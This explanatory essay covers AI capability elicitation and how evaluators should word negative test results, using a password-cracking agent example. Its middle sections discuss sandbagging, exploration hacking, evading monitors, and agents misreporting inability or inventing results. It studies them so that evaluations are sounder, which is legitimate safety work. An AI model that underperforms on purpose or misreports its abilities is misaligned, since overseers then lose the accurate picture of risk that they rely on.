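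In the password case, the agent gave up early and lacked a necessary tool, which are both spurious failures. METR also lists a model's mistaken claim that it can't do something as a spurious failure. An evaluator following the guidelines would install the disassembler, tell the agent its remaining budget and run the test again. METR wants someone to read every unsuccessful run in the final test and explain what went wrong. The tested agent is a poor choice for that job, since it would have to recognise that its own reason for stopping was wrong.

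### Does the safety margin of 2024 still fit?

An evaluator can also allow for ability that the tests missed by keeping a *safety margin*, the gap between the measured score and the danger threshold. To find out how large this margin should be, METR compared a series of agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The agents attempted 195 tasks, including programming, server repair and research questions, with up to 500,000 tokens for each task.

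| GPT-4 agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions; simple scaffold | 5% |
| June 2023 release; simple scaffold | 30% |
| June 2023 release; METR's best scaffold | 38% |

OpenAI's further training improved the results about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did. METR added better tools and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that chose among eight possible actions at each step. The resulting gain of 8 percentage points was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

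The experiment could have exaggerated the gains, because METR chose tasks of suitable difficulty for these agents and spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. It could also have understated them, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, did not try several obvious techniques, and did not focus on dangerous abilities, which OpenAI may have done less to improve.

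METR's protocol shows what such a gain could mean for a safety decision. It divides tasks into seven levels by the time they take a person, from 1–4 minutes up to 64–256 hours, and adds the success rates at each level to get a total, L. The model's time horizon in hours is then

H = 4^L / 60

A model that completes 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks in the first five levels, and none in the last two, has L = 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Raising its success rate by 8 percentage points at every level would add 0.56 to L and multiply the horizon by about 2.2. This is only an illustration, because the experiment used different tasks and a model can't improve on 100%.

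METR offered what it called a very conservative bound rather than recommending a fixed multiplier. It thought a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in the effective computation used to train it.

Neither figure is much use for today's leading models. The GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but AISI found newer models still improving at 50 million. Raising the token budget alone increased their estimated horizon on cyber tasks about sevenfold. The one-hour bound may still be sensible for weak models, but Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a post by a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity. METR now calculates horizons differently, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. Evaluators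 need to measure the margin on the current model and the kind of task in question, because a change that barely affects one score can double another.

### Could the model do better in use than in the test?

The red team could still underestimate the model's abilities if the model behaves differently outside the test. Redwood Research uses the term *generalization-bounding elicitation* for work that tries to determine how dangerous the model could become if something in real use brought out behaviour that the test did not.

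One approach is to prompt a helpful-only model. The developer lists every reason the model might underperform, including sandbagging, an aversion to causing harm and a habit of imitating human limitations. Training the model to be helpful should remove any of these that appear often during training. An aversion to harm probably appears often if the training includes some harmful requests. Sandbagging may not appear often, because a model could sandbag only on a few strategically important tests.

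A developer who can't argue that sandbagging is unlikely has to train the model on the dangerous task itself. This works only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks, so that training can correct it. Suppose a developer trains the model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. One of the test tasks is colluding with another AI system, and the model does badly at it. The model may be sandbagging on that task alone, in which case training on the first five might not correct it.

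The training also has to reward the model's best work. People can't demonstrate or recognise a strategy that is better than any they know, and models don't always work best by imitating people. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but a model could defeat it by *exploration hacking*, or avoiding promising strategies so that training can't reward them. Redwood Research suggests that people could propose strategies and check that the model tries them.

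Redwood Research also thought sandbagging unlikely at the time, partly because models could barely reason about deception. That reason has weakened, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when pushed to evade monitors. Redwood also argued that a model that sandbags on a few tasks creates a suspicious gap in its results, while one that sandbags on many gives its developer more chances to train the habit away. This argument has held up better, but the gap is suspicious only if people know roughly how well the model should do, and for an unfamiliar ability they may not.

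In a self-run evaluation, the model may also decide which tasks go into training and which results look suspicious, and either decision could keep a hidden ability from being found.

### When the conditions change

These arguments apply to what Redwood Research calls a *stationary deployment*, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Real conditions change whenever someone publishes a better scaffold or training method, so a developer can treat the deployment as a series of fixed periods and repeat the evaluation as methods improve. The red team can read the same new research as the attackers, so it should keep its advantage.

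This works only while the model stays on secure servers, where the developer can respond to a worrying result. After a theft or an open release, the developer can repeat the tests but can't withdraw the model. Under METR's protocol, anyone deciding on an open release should therefore allow for the fine-tuning that others might do later. An agent that reports "not capable" can't make such allowances, and a copy of it could be using a disassembler the same day.

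### Positive controls

A failure is better evidence of absence if the test would probably have found the ability had it been there. Let π be the probability that the model has the ability, as judged before the test, and d the chance that the test detects the ability if it is present. After a failure, the probability that the model has it is

π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

If the prior probability π that the system has the ability is 50%, failing a test that detects the ability 90% of the time lowers that probability to about 9%. If the test detects it only 20% of the time, the probability falls to just 44%.

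*Positive controls*, cases in which the ability is known to be present, give a rough estimate of d. METR recommends running the whole procedure on a reference model whose results are roughly predictable, and suggests password-locked models as a further check. If a procedure finds 18 of 20 hidden abilities, 90% is a reasonable first estimate of d. This estimate will be too high if abilities that researchers hide on purpose are easier to find than naturally hidden ones. Redwood Research notes that such a check can only show whether elicitation reaches a level of ability that someone has already observed, and that a model might sandbag on the check.

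Testing the model on easier versions of the task is a control that takes fewer resources. Success should approach 100% as tasks get easier, so frequent failure on easy ones suggests a problem with elicitation. METR also warns against trusting the total score of a model that fails many short tasks but completes some month-long ones.

METR's GPT-4o tests included an easy version of the password case. The agent had to find a password that a program would accept, without using Ghidra or similar tools. METR estimates that this takes a person about three minutes. If the developer's agent failed this too, the sandbox or the prompt would be the first thing to check. If it succeeded, its failure on the harder program would be stronger evidence that it lacks the ability, although a better scaffold might still have let it solve that program. If a stronger model solved the harder program in the same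 sandbox, that would prove the task was possible there.

### Two attempts to set an upper bound

In 2024, METR tested two early versions of OpenAI's o1, o1-preview and o1-mini. Neither outperformed the best public model METR had tested, but METR said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A little work on the scaffold had already produced substantial gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable when METR's access ended. The low scores were therefore no reason to expect that another team would also get low scores. METR was similarly cautious in its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) because it had done only basic elicitation on that model.

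In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model crosses when it can do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The automated tests no longer ruled out that ability, so the conclusion rested mainly on the survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether better scaffolding and tools could, with more than 50% probability, make the model a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months. This is a better question than the ones most benchmarks address, because it specifies a period and allows for further elicitation.

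Anthropic reports that none of the 16 thought so. At first, 11 called it unlikely, 3 called it likely and 2 said the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five who had answered positively, some of whom had made other comments that seemed inconsistent with their answers. It found that they had been considering a different or easier threshold, or were more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic does not mention following up with the other 11, who could also have misread the question, and rechecking only the positive answers could lower their number but not raise it.

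The staff's reasons also leave the elicitation premise in doubt. Several thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job but lacked the right tools, scaffolding and awareness of context, and they expected fixing this to take significant effort. Anthropic had also broadened the survey beyond the power users it had consulted before, partly because power users' work might be unusually easy to automate. The broader sample is more representative of the company, but the people who get the most from a model are especially informative when estimating an upper bound on what it can do.

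A mistaken survey would have done less damage because Anthropic's safeguards did not depend entirely on it. The model already ran under the security standard that the threshold requires, and Anthropic prepared the kind of sabotage risk report it would have had to write if the model had crossed the threshold.

Its evidence on biological weapons is closer to human-bounding elicitation. Experts with PhDs used Opus 4.6 to write protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, and the protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have been concerned by an average below 1.8, a limit it had lowered from 4.5 after consulting experts. The result was above both limits. The participants were probably more skilled than many attackers, which strengthens the case that the ability is absent, but they had only three days, and an attacker could take much longer.

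### Can anyone show that an ability is absent?

Benchmarks are becoming less useful for showing that an ability is absent. Opus 4.6 succeeds at more than 80% of METR's time-horizon tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for its horizon extends to 60 hours. The METR researcher estimates that just having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at the current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the leading models. Studies of how much a model helps people can take months, and outsiders may distrust a company's survey of its own staff. The post also considers independent auditors with access to company information, but efforts to set up such audits are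 at an early stage.

Barnett and Thiergart's argument about optimal elicitation could lead one to conclude that tests can never show an ability is absent. Redwood Research treats the effectiveness of elicitation as "a messy empirical question" that evidence can help answer. The two positions are closer than they look. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a sufficiently strong team could in principle set an upper limit on misuse by people, and Redwood Research accepts that no team can stand in for everyone who might improve an open model.

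To set an upper bound on what a particular actor could get a model to do, testers need to elicit its abilities better than that actor could, but not optimally. Suppose the actor is a lone attacker working over the next three months with a model that stays on secure servers. A well-equipped team could reasonably claim an upper bound for that attacker if its positive controls worked and it had good evidence that the model wasn't withholding the ability, though the claim could still be wrong.

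Failed tests are much weaker evidence that an ability is absent when the concern is what a model might do to pursue its own aims. The team then has to match the model's best strategies, which may be better than anything people can demonstrate or recognise. Failed tests can still be evidence that the ability is absent if the model also struggles with much easier tasks. If it can do those tasks, no method described here gives a reliable upper bound on its ability.

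## How should evaluators word a negative result?

Most evaluators will never have the evidence for an upper bound on what a model can do, but they still have to report the result, and someone may act on their wording. An evaluator could describe the same 30 failed runs as "the model cannot do this" or "the model did not do this", but the runs establish only the second.

### Four statements of rising strength

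After a failed test, an evaluator can make one of four claims, each harder to support than the one above it in the table.

| Name | What the evaluator claims | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The model did not succeed in this configuration | Complete logs, a correct grader and a task that works |
| Rate | The model's success rate in this configuration is below x | Enough independent attempts at a suitable sample of tasks |
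| Effort | The model did not reach this level with a stated amount of elicitation | Tests in many configurations, an analysis of the failures, and positive controls |
| Bound | A stated actor with stated resources could not reach this level before a stated date | All of the above, plus good reason to think that the elicitation beat the actor's and that the model was not withholding ability |

A record makes no prediction, whereas a rate claim predicts the results of further attempts under the same conditions. An effort claim covers many more configurations, which gives a reader some reason to expect failure in similar ones, but only a bound is a claim about what somebody else could achieve.

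Evaluators should rarely word a negative result as an upper limit on what the system can do. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability.

An effort claim also needs a minimum amount of effort. METR (2024) recommends at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent, together with the best available scaffold. The scaffold should at least let the model reason step by step and use a command line. An evaluator who did less should report a record or a rate instead.

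Some common phrases make it unclear which claim the evaluator is making. A developer that ran no tests could truthfully say "We found no evidence of this capability." "The model is not yet capable" sounds like an upper limit on what the model can do, but it doesn't specify who would be trying to elicit the capability. "The model stayed below our threshold" means almost nothing unless the developer set a numerical threshold in advance, in which case it is a clear record.

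### What a report has to disclose

Suppose the agent in the password case fails all 30 attempts in its sandbox and reports, "I cannot do this." A reader needs the details in this table to judge that claim.

| What to disclose | Invented entry for the password case |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider and safeguards | The March version, on the developer's own service, with safeguards on |
| Who ran and graded the test | The agent ran it and decided when to stop; the program checked each password; a person read the logs |
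| Prompt and scaffold | One prompt, printed in full; a simple loop with no memory between attempts |
| Tools | A command line, but no disassembler or internet access |
| Token budget | 2 million tokens per attempt, of which the agent used 300,000 on average; nobody knows whether longer runs would help |
| Attempts and tasks | 30 fresh attempts at one program |
| Failure analysis | The agent gave up for lack of a disassembler in 24 attempts and ran out of guesses in 6 |
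| Positive control | None |
| Checks for cheating and withholding | A person found no cheating in the logs; nobody tested for sandbagging |
| Retest triggers | A disassembler, a larger budget, a new scaffold or a new model version |

The provider matters because the same model can have materially different abilities when served by different companies. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that test AI, gives the example of a provider that accepts less text or compresses the model's parameters. It advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores, because a large discrepancy may mean they are testing a degraded copy. Evaluators should also state whether safeguards were on and describe any attempt to get around them. Otherwise, readers can't tell how many failures were refusals.

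According to NAAIMES, evaluators should log each change they made, including settings they later discarded, along with the reason for it and its effect on the results. The discarded settings are the main evidence for a claim about effort, because they show what the evaluator tried before giving up.

If a model writes that it is being tested, evaluators should report this with the score and discuss how it might have affected the result. If they use a language model to search the logs for such remarks or for cheating, they should check its findings against human judgments on a sample.

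The report should also disclose conflicts of interest. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the model's developer. When a model evaluates itself, the report should list the model as a conflict of interest and state whether it chose the tasks, fixed the code, graded the answers or wrote the summary.

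Evaluators should also state what would make a negative result out of date. AISI lists changes that call for new tests. Some are changes to the system, such as a web search tool, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. Others happen outside the system, such as the release of a new agent framework or the discovery of a new elicitation method.

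### Rewriting "I cannot do this"

The agent worded its claim as a bound but didn't specify an actor, resources or a date. Below is the same result worded at each strength.

| Claim | Rewritten sentence | Does the evidence allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Record | "The agent did not recover the password in 30 attempts without a disassembler or internet access." | Yes |
| Rate | "In this configuration, the agent recovers this program's password in fewer than 10% of attempts (95% confidence)." | Yes, because every attempt started afresh |
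| Effort | "After two weeks' work with a disassembler, three scaffolds and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, the model recovered no passwords from 40 programs." | No, because nobody has done this work |
| Bound | "Before April 2027, a lone attacker with $10,000 and access only through the public service could not use this model to break into more than one in ten such programs." | No, because the sandbox test was much weaker than the attacker's likely efforts |

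The 10% in the rate claim is the limit for 30 straight failures, rounded up from 9.5%. The words "this program's password" are necessary because the agent attempted only one program.

The developer could reasonably publish this:

> In 30 fresh attempts without a disassembler or internet access, the agent did not recover the password from the one program tested. It usually stopped with most of its budget unused, so the result does not show what it could do with better tools or longer runs.

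The agent can report in the same way. Its instructions could require it to give the number of attempts, the tools it lacked, the share of the budget it left unused and what it would try next, and not to state a general inability. What it would try next would often be the next configuration to test. The developer still has to check the report against the logs, since agents sometimes invent results.

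Suppose the developer then installs a disassembler, runs 30 more attempts and gets six successes. The original record is still true, but the report should lead with the six successes, because "did not succeed" would now mislead anyone who missed that the earlier attempts were made without a disassembler.

If the agent fails again, the developer can work towards an effort claim by collecting more programs and trying to improve the agent on some of them. NAAIMES recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets so that tuning can't inflate the reported score: two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the configuration and 20–30% for the final test. With 40 programs, the sets might contain 3, 28 and 9.

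Dividing the programs into tuning and reserved sets weakens a negative result, because nine failures on nine reserved programs are still consistent with a success rate of up to 28%. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator who expects failure can lower this limit by running the final configuration on the 28 tuning programs too. If the model fails on all of them, those failures also count, because tuning on a program could only have made success there more likely. With 37 failures on 37 randomly chosen programs, the limit falls to 7.8%. This works only if the model fails on every program. If it solves any of the tuning programs, the evaluator has to go back to the reserved set for a fair estimate.

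### What official guidance asks for

AISI's elicitation protocol is a checklist that its Science of Evaluations team developed over two months. The part on scientific rigour covers experimental design. Researchers choose a baseline for comparison, decide on a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also guard against data leakage, in which information from the test gets into the material used to improve the model, and account for differences between the practice tasks and the test.

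Another part of the checklist covers how staff share knowledge within the institute. They report results in the same format and include techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. The rest of the checklist is about elicitation itself: designing good prompts and scaffolds, finding and fixing egregious failures, making sure the model has suitable tools, and trying all the prompting techniques that might help.

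A team that completes this checklist will have most of the evidence for an effort claim, but it won't have a rule for when to stop. AISI describes the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms, and two competent teams could reasonably disagree about whether they had tried enough. A report should therefore describe the effort as well as state that the team followed a protocol.

The international guidance leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation in it and still write "cannot" when the evidence supports only "did not". It also excludes tests of agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them.

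The term "upper bound" can also mislead. NAAIMES describes an evaluator measuring the "upper bound" of a model's capability by improving the prompt over successive runs. The best score found this way is still a lower bound on that capability, but a policymaker who took the term literally would conclude that nobody could get a higher score.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. According to NAAIMES, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Song and colleagues explain internal validity as measuring real capabilities rather than quirks of the test, and external validity as how well results carry over to real use.

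The developer in the password case would have trouble meeting two of these requirements, because the missing disassembler is a quirk of the sandbox and a thief would not face the same restriction. Reproducibility would be easier, since anyone who repeated the test with the same poor tools would probably also get a score of zero.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for such models since August 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability.

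### How evaluators word failures in practice

Published wording varies, even among careful evaluators. AISI stated that no model had completed its simulated network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. This statement records what was observed and includes the most important condition, the token budget.

Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold is closer to an upper bound on the model's capability, although it rested mainly on a staff survey. To match this evidence, Anthropic could have written, "We surveyed 16 staff and asked five of them follow-up questions, after which none of the 16 expected the model to be able to replace a junior researcher within three months."

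A negative result can depend on the scoring rule. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small model could find nine flaws planted in a short program. With a full set of conventional security tools and hand-made inputs around the model, the system found all nine. Without the hand-made parts, the model found none if it had to crash the program for a flaw to count, and two if it only had to point to the right line of code. The abstract gives both figures, so readers can see the difference.

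Elsewhere in the paper, Riegler and colleagues are less careful and write that the small model "cannot construct" the inputs needed to trigger the flaws. "Did not construct" would have matched the evidence. They limit the result to one target under specific configurations, and they did not vary the model's size or the program it examined.

Readers of academic papers often can't tell which configuration failed. Gringras and Salahshoor searched the full text of 3,052 papers for the settings that mattered for each model. Only 36 papers (1.18%) disclosed all of them, and the rate was still only 3% among papers from 2026. Authors usually described their prompting strategy (71.9%), but rarely stated whether a model that could use tools had access to them (5.6%). Only 18.4% of papers gave the date of the evaluation, which matters because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name.

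Small omissions can compound. If nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's performance and their effects multiply, the model keeps only 39% of its performance (0.9^9). Gringras and Salahshoor applied the same reasoning to SWE-bench Verified, where nine successive downgrades lowered a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. They offer this only as an illustration. Six of the nine steps are estimates drawn from other comparisons, and the three measured steps also involved a change of model.

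By the same audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general when the study evaluated particular models. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and older model, without reasoning or tools. The study's abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads only the headline can't tell which model was tested or under what conditions.

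The audit tested whether negative findings come mainly from outdated models and found no clear difference between papers with negative and positive conclusions. Those with negative conclusions used models very slightly closer to the best available, but the difference could easily have been chance. Poor reporting therefore seems to be a general habit, although a language model extracted the data and may have missed some disclosures. An undisclosed setting also doesn't show that the test was bad.

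Developers' safety frameworks, which set out how companies will handle severe risks, are not much more specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria from established risk management. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The median was 17% on risk analysis and evaluation, the dimension that covers measurable thresholds for risk. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion in this dimension would score only 39%.

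These scores measure written commitments, and a company may test more thoroughly than its policy promises. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Outsiders can't check a claim that a model stayed below a threshold if they can't tell where that threshold is.

Riegler and colleagues propose that developers publish capability as a lower bound and disclose the elicitation conditions behind it. They say a developer should also keep monitoring its model if it can still observe how people use it, and should do the elicitation work before releasing a model's parameters. They also want independent evaluators to have the resources to try what the developer could not.

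This proposal would help with negative results, since "0%, with no disassembler" could prompt someone to repeat the test with one. But it leaves open who should then update the figure. Riegler and colleagues point out that European rules have no clear category for someone who builds a new scaffold around an existing model. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the original training computation, and building a scaffold uses no training computation. Someone could therefore make a published negative result obsolete without a clear duty to report it.

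### Are results with so many conditions any use?

A report should put the condition most likely to change a negative result in the same sentence as the result, because people will quote that sentence. The other conditions can go in a table. An official who has to approve or delay a release may find a page of conditions worse than no answer, and that complaint is fair when the conditions would fit any test, as "performance may differ in other settings" would. Such a caveat won't change anyone's decision. If the report says "the sandbox had no disassembler", the official knows what to ask for next.

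The decision determines how strong the claim must be. A rate claim is enough for an IT department that wants to know whether this agent, in this sandbox, can help staff who have lost their passwords, provided the test programs resemble the department's own. A developer that offers the model through a monitored service might act on a well-supported effort claim with clear retest triggers, because it can withdraw the model if someone finds a better method. An open release needs a bound that allows for fine-tuning and years of improvements to scaffolds.

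If the evidence falls short of what a decision requires, the official can order more tests, restrict access or assume that the capability is present. Riegler and colleagues argue that restricting a model isn't enough on its own, but accept it as a rational precaution when a developer can't tell what capabilities others will elicit from it. Calling the result "not capable" would hide the need to choose among these options.

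Precise claims are also easier to prove wrong. If a lone attacker breaks into half of such programs in February 2027 with $10,000 and the public service, the bound in the password case was false. The same event would not clearly disprove "The model is not capable", because the evaluators could reply that they had a different set-up in mind.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist of 13 disclosures and estimate that the three central ones would take about 500 characters, or two sentences. These are the exact model version, the level of model that the conclusion covers and whether reasoning was on. When an agent tests itself, it is just as important to disclose its tools, the share of the budget it used and who decided to stop. ISED suggests matching the amount of disclosure to the system's risks, so a test of a model's spelling would need much less detail than a test of its hacking ability.

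### What a public report can leave out

A full account of a failure can help people who want to misuse the model. If evaluators report that a model failed a test of a dangerous ability only because it lacked one particular tool, attackers learn which tool to install. Song and colleagues note that a company or country may want to warn others that a new system could help criminals, but that methods for bringing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share.

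ISED distinguishes three audiences for the findings. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls, and the developer may need the full findings to fix the problem. Evaluators should not publish techniques for getting around safeguards, test questions that contain dangerous information, or test questions that would lose their value if a model were trained on them. They can instead explain how they created and checked the questions, and perhaps give harmless invented examples.

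Most of what a reader needs to judge a negative result isn't sensitive. The model version, the number of attempts, the token budget and the identity of the grader give an attacker little help. In an effort claim, evaluators can describe the size of the effort without giving the full method. For example, they might state publicly that six specialists worked for a month and fine-tuned the model on expert demonstrations, but share the prompts, the demonstrations and the list of near misses only with the developer and a government institute.

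It is harder to decide whether to reveal that scores were still rising when the budget ran out, but in most cases the evaluator should. This tells attackers that spending more would probably help, though they can discover that by spending more. An official who doesn't know that scores were still rising will put too much trust in a low score.

Secrecy can also protect poor work, because the public can't check a claim about how hard the evaluator tried if the methods are confidential. A trusted body that has seen the details can state publicly whether it agrees with the wording. The evaluator should also state what kinds of material the report leaves out, so that readers can tell whether a failure analysis was withheld or never done.
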